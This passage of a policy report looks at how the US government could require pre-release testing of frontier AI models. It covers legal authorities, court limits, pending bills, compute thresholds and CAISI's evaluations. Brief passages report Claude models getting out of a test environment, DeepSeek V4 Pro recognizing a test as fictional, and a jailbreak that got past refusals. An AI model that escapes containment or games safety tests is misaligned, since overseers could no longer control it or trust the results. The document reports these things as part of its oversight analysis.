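These emergency powers are most useful against foreign developers, who are harder to reach under the Defense Production Act. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency over information technology from foreign adversaries, and Commerce can now prohibit transactions in such technology or allow them on conditions. It used this authority in 2024 to ban Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Commerce could similarly require a Chinese developer to submit its model for testing or leave the American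 market. The threat of a ban would have little effect on a developer that publishes its weights and earns no money from American users.

To use the same powers on an American developer, the government would have to point to a foreign interest, such as an overseas investor. Nearly every large AI company has one, so this reading would give the President control over most of the industry. In February 2026, the Supreme Court rejected a similarly ambitious reading in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, holding that the Act does not authorize tariffs even though it lets the President "regulate" imports.

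The Act also bars the President from using it to restrict the flow of "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied on this exception to block restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A developer of open-weight models could argue that weights are informational materials too.

### Conditions on federal purchasing

The government can refuse to buy a model it has not tested. In May 2026 an advocacy group urged officials to screen advanced models before public release and withhold contracts from those that failed, according to the Miami Herald's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. A contract could impose all the duties discussed here, requiring a seller to disclose its test results, provide the weights, and even delay a public release until the tests were complete.

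The legal basis is a 1949 statute, still in force with no expiry date, that lets the President set policies for economical and efficient purchasing. President Trump already set conditions on AI purchases in July 2025, when he ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

Courts have asked for a real connection between a condition placed on contractors and what the government is buying. Several federal appeals courts refused to let President Biden require government contractors to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19. Testing the product being sold is much more closely connected to the purchase than vaccinating workers is. The connection weakens if the government demands access to every model a contractor trains, including those the government does not plan to buy, and it weakens further if the contractor must delay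 sales to other customers.

A company can avoid purchasing conditions by not selling to the government. Commerce could still use section 705 to demand test results from an American company that publishes its weights, has no federal contracts and takes no foreign investment. But officials would have no clear power to obtain a copy of the model before the company publishes it, or to delay publication.

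### How courts could limit an order

The Supreme Court set the basic limit on presidential orders to private business in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Court ruled 6–3 against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Justice Jackson wrote the opinion that later courts have followed most closely. He argued that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and least when the President acts against Congress's will. Where Congress has not acted, the extent of the President's power is uncertain, and Jackson called this area a "zone of twilight".

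The requisition power in the Defense Production Act was still in force when Truman seized the steel mills, but he did not use it, and his lawyers complained that its procedures were slow. A President who seized model weights today would be in a worse position, because Congress has since let that power expire.

The best reply is that *Youngstown* does not apply to an order that a statute authorizes. Congress would have authorized a demand for reports under section 705, so Jackson would have placed it in the category where presidential power is greatest. The government could add that borrowing a model for testing differs from taking over a steel mill, since the developer keeps its property and continues to run its business. This is a good answer for reports, but it fails for a general duty to wait because no statute creates one.

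Even with a statute to cite, a President would face the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before the executive exercises power of great economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court would not let the Environmental Protection Agency rely on a little-used clause of the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity generation away from coal. It also noted that Congress had repeatedly considered and declined to enact similar schemes. A challenger to an AI order could make the same point. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported in September that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow.

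The government's best defense against the major questions doctrine is to keep the order narrow. Requiring about 15 companies to submit documents they mostly already have, under a clause Congress wrote for collecting information, would hardly transform the economy. The government could also argue that the doctrine does not apply to national security, a view Justice Kavanaugh expressed in 2025. The tariff ruling weakened that argument, since three of the six justices in the majority applied the doctrine to a President who had declared an emergency. A reporting order would probably survive anyway, but an order that used the Defense Production Act to license new models probably would not.

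Procedure is a smaller obstacle, because Congress has exempted much of this field from the usual rulemaking requirements. After a President signs an order, an agency usually has to write the detailed duties. The Administrative Procedure Act generally makes agencies publish a draft rule, consider comments and give reasons for the final version, and courts can strike down a rule if the agency skips a step. But rules under the Defense Production Act normally need only a 30-day comment period, which an agency can waive in urgent circumstances. Export rules are exempt from nearly all of the usual procedure and from most of the usual court review. Rulemaking can still be slow despite these exemptions, and EO 14110 lasted almost fifteen months without a final reporting rule.

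A developer forced to report test results might claim that the government was compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. Courts usually accept rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts, but they object to rules that require statements involving contested opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A report that a model completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks is much closer to plain fact, and requiring it would be easier to defend if it went confidentially to an agency. A requirement to report whether a model is "biased" would be more vulnerable to challenge.

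A duty to wait resembles a prior restraint, a rule against publishing without official permission. Courts are most hostile to that kind of restriction. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, challenged the export licences that the government then required for publishing encryption code. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Developers of open-weight models would rely on the same reasoning.

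The strongest response is that weights are mainly machinery. Programmers read source code to learn from one another, but nobody reads a model's billions of numbers for ideas. The government could also say that it is testing whether a model can break into computers, whatever opinions the model expresses. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and the Court gave considerable weight to national security. But Congress had passed that law by large majorities, and a President acting alone should expect less deference. A short, fixed waiting period with quick access to a court would be much easier to defend than an open-ended one. The Supreme Court has demanded similar safeguards since the 1960s when officials review films before release.

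An order to hand over weights would also raise a property claim. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, but that a company has no claim to compensation if it submits secret data in return for permission to sell a pesticide, knowing how the government may use the data. Unlike a statute with published terms, a sudden demand for a finished model would fit that pattern badly. But the usual remedy is payment, so the test might still go ahead.

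### The bills that would supply the power

Congress could settle most of these disputes by passing a law. The findings of an earlier Senate bill cited September 2023 testimony that the government "may lack authorities" to respond to the dangers of frontier models. Several current bills would grant some such authorities. Three of them have published texts, which differ considerably in what they would require of developers.

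The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, comes closest to compulsory government testing. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a program that includes classified tests and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those of sophisticated attackers. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Before then, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight and draw up options that include nationalization.

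The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would rely on private auditors. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* identifies it as one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. The largest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department to assess their risk controls and report at least every six months. Commerce would see the reports and could order extra assessments, but the bill does not have officials test the models.

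U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would assign the testing to the NSA. A developer would have to give the agency the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release.

The American AI Security Act would also send models to the NSA, which would evaluate whether they could assist cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 18 September, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site.

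| Bill | Tester | Coverage | Duty | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Energy Department | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Take part in testing, hand over materials on request, and do not release while in breach | At least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025; not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Obernolte, Trahan) | Private organizations licensed by Commerce | Models above 10^26 operations; licensed assessments only for the largest developers | Publish safety plans and reports; give assessors access | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order | Introduced July 2026; not enacted |
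| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | NSA | Models that do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health | Give the NSA the model 21 days before release; register it with NIST | At least $100,000 a day, after seven days to comply | Introduced July 2026; not enacted |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | NSA | The most powerful models | Give the NSA full access before release | Mills gives none | Introduced September 2026; not enacted |

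None of the three published texts makes a good result a condition of release. Under S. 2938, a developer may not release a model while it is refusing to take part or to hand over materials. Once it has complied, it could release the model the day after a terrible report. The bill also leaves unclear whether a developer has "participated" if the department has its weights but has not finished the test. Under Warner's bill, the NSA would send the developer security guidance, which the developer could ignore. Both bills would require developers to hand over materials, and Warner's would add a short fixed wait, but neither would set up a licensing system.

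The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it would not give the government a routine test. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, then a final order lasting 90 days, which he could renew after a new finding. A developer could ask for a hearing and challenge the final order in court. Wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

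Except in such an emergency, developers could probably ignore much of what their assessors recommended. Bullock criticized the earlier draft for letting a developer hire an auditor, open its records and then do little about the findings. The introduced bill requires a developer to describe its response in writing and submit the assessor's opinion of that response, but it still sets no fine for failing to fix the problem.

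The bills also differ in which developers they cover. The FRONTIER Act requires licensed assessments only for developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company that had spent $12 billion but earned $4 billion would be exempt, however capable its model. Commerce could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Warner's bill has no size limit and covers any model that has dangerous enough abilities or could be modified to have them. A new board at NIST would work out how to recognize such models. Until it did, a small developer might not know whether the law applied to it.

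None of the three bills specifies which kinds of input testers should try. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, since it requires developers to publish the kinds of output each model can produce. A tester could comply fully with any of the three bills while examining only a model's responses to typed text.

The fines in Warner's bill start at $100,000 and look too small for the companies it is aimed at. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much about every minute, although a court could impose a larger fine. To avoid a penalty, a developer in breach would have to withdraw the model and give it to the NSA within seven days. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a developer of an open-weight model that missed the deadline could never fully comply. A related House bill promoted by Representative Ted Lieu would set fines of up to $20 million a day, according to his office's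 *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action*, and would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

The FRONTIER Act could also reduce a President's power. Section 8 would be the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An export directive based on that risk would become unenforceable, and the developer could sue. A President could probably still order companies to report test results, because a report does not restrict a model. It would be much harder to use other laws to delay a release on safety grounds. For developers, this protection may matter as much as the bill's limits on state AI laws.

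Congress has little time left to pass any of these bills. Any that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Mills reported in September that the Great American AI Act draft and an earlier proposal from Senator Marsha Blackburn had not reached a floor vote. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which has charge of S. 2938, published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

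## Deciding which models must be tested

Any mandate, whether it rests on an executive order or a statute, needs a rule for deciding which models it covers. A mandate for all AI models would cover millions. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, listed 3,192,960 in its public catalogue, *Models*, in late October 2026. The total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, or about 2,500 new models a day, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

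Most models in the catalogue are hardly used. The AI Wire reports that 85.6% have had fewer than 200 downloads in total, and that 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. But that 1.5% is still about 44,000 models. Many models in the catalogue are altered copies of others, and *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts the number of mainline open language models that the rest build on at about 1,500.

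The counts fall steeply for more important models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calls a model notable if, for example, it improved on the best score on a recognized benchmark or reached over a million monthly users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, and Fudan University gives the survey's 2025 figure as 95. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that a typical year has brought about three notable models trained with more than a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. A duty to test could therefore apply to three models a year or to three million models, depending on where the government draws the line. The line could depend on training compute, the developer's spending or revenue, how many people use the model, or what the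 model can do.

### Training compute

Lawmakers have most often chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A standard estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to work out the model's output, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. N counts only active parameters because many large models use a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and the idle ones add almost no work.

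| Invented model | Active parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Operations (C) | Above 10^25 (EU line)? | Above 10^26 (US line)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 trillion | 16.7 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Barely |
| Mid-sized | 100 billion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Sparse, 1 trillion parameters in total | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Small | 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | No | No |

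The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 training operations. President Biden's order used 10^26, as do two of the current bills, so the European rules would cover the mid-sized model but the American ones would not. The sparse model has as many parameters as the very large one but uses only a twentieth of them at a time, so it falls below both thresholds. It would need about 333 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26.

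A compute rule has several advantages. A developer can calculate C before training begins, so it knows early whether the duty will apply and can plan for the test. C also doesn't depend on an official's opinion of what is dangerous, and models with more training compute tend to score better on benchmarks.

Outsiders, though, can rarely check the number. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts or dataset sizes, Fudan University notes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the three jurisdictions it compared had an independent technical way to verify what developers reported. Epoch AI makes its own estimates, but even those it labels "likely" may be off by a factor of ten. A model estimated at 3 × 10^25 operations might have taken 3 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds, or 3 × 10^26, which is above both.

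A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models (with a range of 103 to 306) would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and that 81 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

Officials could keep raising the compute threshold to hold the workload steady, but a model that was dangerous last year is still dangerous after larger ones appear. They could instead cover the ten models with the most training compute, which is how Epoch AI defines the frontier, but a developer could not tell whether its model was in the top ten without seeing its competitors' figures. There is also no agreed compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements, and the compute limits they set for regulating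 or banning training run from 10^22 to 10^27, a hundred-thousand-fold range.

### How a strong model can fall below the line

The compute formula counts only the operations used to train the model itself. In distillation, a developer has a large model answer many questions and trains a smaller model on the answers. The small model acquires much of the large one's skill, but its own training may take only the 1.8 × 10^24 operations in the table's last row. A law could also count the large model's compute, but then even a tiny model trained on a chatbot's published answers might have 10^26 operations added to its total and require testing.

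Later training causes a similar problem. A company could download the mid-sized model and use another 10^24 operations to make it better at hacking. The total would rise by about 6% and stay under the American line. If the law counted only each developer's own work, the company would fall far below the European line too.

Longer reasoning at run time needs no extra training. A user can let a model write a million tokens of reasoning before it answers, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. For the mid-sized model, a million tokens of reasoning takes about 2 × 10^17 operations, roughly a hundred-millionth of what its training took. C does not change, even if the model now solves problems it failed before. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to govern models after training, suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers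 at once may require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples repeatedly.

High compute can also be a poor guide to a model's capability. Grok 4, from xAI, had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

Ansari would still keep compute thresholds as a first filter, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends much the same. That seems right, as long as nobody treats low compute as proof that a model is safe.

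### Spending, revenue and reach

A rule based on money applies to the developer rather than the model. Large companies already have audited accounts, and a covered company can't escape the rule by distilling its models, because the rule covers everything it makes. The rule would also easily cover the leading laboratories. The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold is $10 billion over three years, and Anthropic spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

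But the rule would exempt a small laboratory that produced a dangerous model cheaply, and a revenue test would exempt one that gave its model away. A law that covered every model from a big company would also include many harmless ones. The AI Wire reports that Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new open models this year to demonstrate their chips, and testers would spend much of their time on these.

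The number of users is a sensible guide to harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but a poor guide to hacking or weapons, where one capable user may be enough. Downloads are an especially bad measure. In the first seven months of 2026, people and programs downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2 1.55 billion times. It is a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, mostly for use in search, and it can't write text or hack into a computer. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. A rule based on reach also can't trigger a test before release, because a model has no users until then.

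### Testing a model to learn whether to test it

A capability threshold comes closest to what officials worry about, and EO 14409 uses one. But it is circular, because the NSA cannot know whether a model passes the threshold for hacking until somebody has measured how well it hacks, and that measurement is a large part of the test that passing the threshold is supposed to trigger. In the voluntary scheme, a developer gets around this by asking. Under a mandate, a developer could avoid the duty by never testing its model thoroughly, and could then say truthfully that it had no evidence the model was covered.

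The subject tested can also decide which models are covered. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 70%, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn study. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the open models tested scored under 10%. A 50% threshold would therefore cover the leading open and closed models if it were applied to the software test, but would exempt nearly every open model if it were applied to the science test.

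The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. This would help catch errors, but the centres would still have to test a model to find out whether it was covered.

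The practical answer is to test in two stages, with a simple screen for many models and a full evaluation for the few that do well on it. The screen might be an automated set of a few hundred tasks that developers run themselves, reporting the results. The score that triggers a full evaluation should be well below the level that worries officials, because a simple test with little elicitation will tend to understate what a model can do.

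In an invented example of this trade-off, 1,000 models go through the screen each year and ten of them are dangerous. If the screen flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the rest, about 59 models go on to a full evaluation instead of 1,000, but there is a 65% chance that at least one dangerous model gets through. With a stricter screen that flags 99% of the dangerous models and 20% of the rest, the chance of a miss falls to about 10%, but the number of full evaluations rises to about 208.

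If screening misses a dangerous closed model, officials can test it again after a warning sign, and its developer can withdraw it. The mistake is permanent once a model's weights are public, which is a good reason to screen open-weight models more strictly than closed ones.

Epoch AI has already done something like a screen from the outside, looking for models above 10^25 operations. It went through recent releases from companies with enough hardware, the top of the public leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. By mid-2025 it had found 33, along with 22 more that it thought were below the line but could not rule out. Where developers gave too little information, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. For models whose compute it already knew, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model,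 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the European line.

A government interested in capability could use the benchmark scores directly, without converting them to estimates of compute. It would still have trouble screening models that make pictures or video. Epoch AI found no standard benchmarks for the leading models of this kind and had to rely on users' preferences and guesses about the developer's resources. A mandate that covers every kind of input would need new screening methods before it could start.

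### When an altered model counts as new

Developers and users keep changing models after a test. The Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face by the summer, with another 180 to 210 appearing each day, according to a report that Constellation Research quotes. By the end of November, 凤凰网 put the figure above 170,000. Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000, Fortune (2026) reports, so the count varies by source.

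Most of these copies don't need their own test. Hugging Face's summer count included 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF alone, a file format popular for running models on ordinary computers. Converting or compressing a model this way makes it easier to run but should not give it new abilities.

Copies without safeguards are more worrying. In late October, one altered version of Qwen3.8-27B, with "Uncensored" in its name, showed 1.73 million downloads on Hugging Face, against 7.52 million for the original. But testing every such copy would waste time. Testers can assume that somebody will remove an open-weight model's refusals, so they can remove them from the original themselves and measure what the model can still do. That one test would also cover most of the uncensored copies.

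Further training can add new abilities, so a mandate does need a trigger for retesting in this case. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. That is reasonable for counting large training runs, but Epoch AI warns that some later variants could be significant in their own right. If a law required a new test only when a single update added at least 10% to a model's training compute, a developer could release ten updates of 5% each, adding half the original compute without triggering a test. The law should therefore count all the changes since the last test. It should probably also require a repeat of the cheap screen after each major update, since a small amount of well-chosen training can have a disproportionately large effect.

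New tools can make a model more dangerous without any change to its weights. Ansari points out that a model of modest ability can become a powerful agent once it has tools, memory and a program that keeps it working towards a goal. If testers gave the model generous tools, later additions would change the result less. If they did not, the developer should have to report when it connects the model to a tool as consequential as a command line. It is harder to decide what to ask of a separate company that adds the tools. Ansari cites a proposal to begin with duties on the original developer and voluntary guidance for everyone downstream, which would at least spare thousands of small software firms a test they could not afford.

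### Models used only inside the company

A mandate that applies before release would not cover a model its developer never releases. Under EO 14409, the government's 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners. A company could use a very capable model to write its own software for a year without ever making that release.

Such a model can still do harm. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could get out of a badly secured test environment, as Anthropic's Claude models did. According to legal analysis that Ansari cites, the EU's AI Act covers models that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions. But regulators have hardly worked out what this means in practice.

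The better trigger would be the first serious internal use, for example when a model gets access to the company's code or starts running without a person approving each step. Compute is useful here because the developer knows it before anyone uses the model. The developer could notify officials when a large training run begins, run the screen when it ends, and arrange a full evaluation before giving the model wide access. But developers make many trial versions and abandon most of them. Requiring tests of each one would slow research without protecting anybody, so the rule should exempt versions that stay in a sealed test environment.

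### The case for narrow coverage

A test costs a small developer as much as a large one. If compliance cost $200,000 in staff time and computing, that would equal about three minutes of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, but a volunteer project would have to stop. Testing some models for hacking ability would also make no sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and a model small enough to run on a phone that helps farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants.

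If developers stopped publishing weights to avoid a test, outside researchers would also lose models whose internals they can study, including for safety work. At the latest meetings of three leading AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, 凤凰网 reports.

These are good arguments against testing everything, but they don't justify exempting all open-weight models or all small developers. The best open models lag behind the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so some will soon have the abilities that now worry officials in closed models. A small model can also be dangerous in a narrow field such as biology, where President Biden's order set a much lower compute threshold. Developers are publishing many more scientific models, with about 14,800 added to Hugging Face from January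 to 20 November 2026, up from about 6,200 in the same period of 2025.

An exemption based on purpose and ability would therefore protect small developers better than one based on size. Speech recognition for one language could be exempt outright, while a model that designs proteins would need a cheap screening test even if two students had made it. Unlike the NSA's threshold, the exemptions would have to be public so that a volunteer with a harmless model could rely on them.

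## Getting access, with or without the developer's help

What officials can learn from testing a model depends on how much access they get. With an ordinary customer's login, they can check whether a product gives out dangerous instructions, but they may learn little about how capable the underlying model is.

### From a login to the training records

The most basic access a tester can have is the public interface, either the chatbot that customers use or the application programming interface (API), which lets a program send the model messages and receive its output. It is the right place to test safeguards because it shows what a criminal could get from the product as an ordinary customer. Refusals and filters make it hard to measure the model's full capability this way. The developer can also change the model without notice, block the account of a tester who keeps asking about nerve agents,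 and read every question the tester sends.

An early interface gives testers the same kind of connection before the model goes on sale. The developer still has time to fix any problems they find, but if it then trains the model for another three weeks, customers will get a version the testers never examined.

To measure a model's full ability, testers need a version with its safeguards removed. Some safeguards are filters that run alongside the model, and a developer can switch them off for a particular account. Others are refusals trained into the weights, and removing those takes a different version of the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on an open-weight Chinese model, compared it with American models. For the capability tests, CAISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their filters off but their trained refusals in place, so refusals could still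 have lowered some scores. For the safeguard tests, it ran the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. With the full text, a tester can often tell whether a model lacked the skill for a task, misread it or chose not to do it. The text may also show that the model recognized the test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. Some developers of closed models show customers only a summary, partly because a competitor could train its own model on the full text. Even the full text is not conclusive, because it may leave out what led to the model's answer.

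With the weights, a tester can run the model on its own computers, where the developer can't see the questions. The tester can repeat the test a year later on exactly the same model, remove the model's refusals, or train it further to see how much ability a determined attacker could add. But the model may behave differently when used through the developer's service. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights and warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

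The most intrusive request is for training records, meaning the data, the logs of training runs and the developer's own experiments. Officials could use them to investigate how a model was made, such as whether the training data contained a benchmark's answers or whether the developer had counted its training compute honestly. They could also look for distillation from a competitor's model. In a joint House report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A tester with only the weights would struggle to prove or disprove such extraction for a particular model. Training records can't show what the finished model can do, though, and nobody could read 15 trillion tokens of text. Officials would have to search the data for particular things and rely on the developer to hand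 over all of it.

### What CAISI's agreements grant

American developers already give CAISI some of this access by agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 that gave the government access to their major new models before and after public release. Both agreements were still in force, under updated memorandums of understanding, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

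The 2026 agreements sound generous as CAISI announced them. Its staff can test models before and after public release and do joint research with the companies. The tests can take place in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and CAISI coordinates them through a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the group draws on the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. A test about pathogens or nuclear material may need expertise and secrets that a standards agency does not have.

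CAISI wrote in the announcement that developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but did not explain how often they decline or which safeguards they leave in. It also mentioned no deadline for handing over a model, no right to weights or training records, and no power to delay a release. The administration has not disclosed the detailed terms. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

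By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since the first agreements. CAISI gave this count on the day it announced the three new agreements, so it doesn't show how much testing has followed from them. CAISI also did not break the count down by company or by whether a test came before or after release.

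Hardly any of this work is public. All the assessments of specific models that NIST has listed since June 2025 are of Chinese models. Reports in June suggested that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. If they did, the instruction did not cover Chinese models, because CAISI published assessments of them in July and September.

### Chinese models that CAISI tested on its own

CAISI's first report of this kind, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. One American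 model did similar work at a 35% lower cost on average.

Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, but it narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test. CAISI also measured how far the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Agreement was about 26% when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the effect.

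For DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 that summer, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers with the settings the developers recommended. To check that it had set each model up properly, it first reproduced scores that the developer had published. For GLM-5.2 it chose a compressed version of the weights, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. The GLM-5.2 report contains scores for both Chinese models and for the American ones. Some of them, in percent, are:

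| Benchmark | Subject | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known browser flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | Not available | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Finding hidden flags | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
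| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The Chinese models nearly match the American ones in science and mathematics but trail badly in hacking and on the private software test.

To turn such scores into a single number, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

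pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On the scale CAISI (2026) used to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and so concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

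DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on cost. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither much weaker on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

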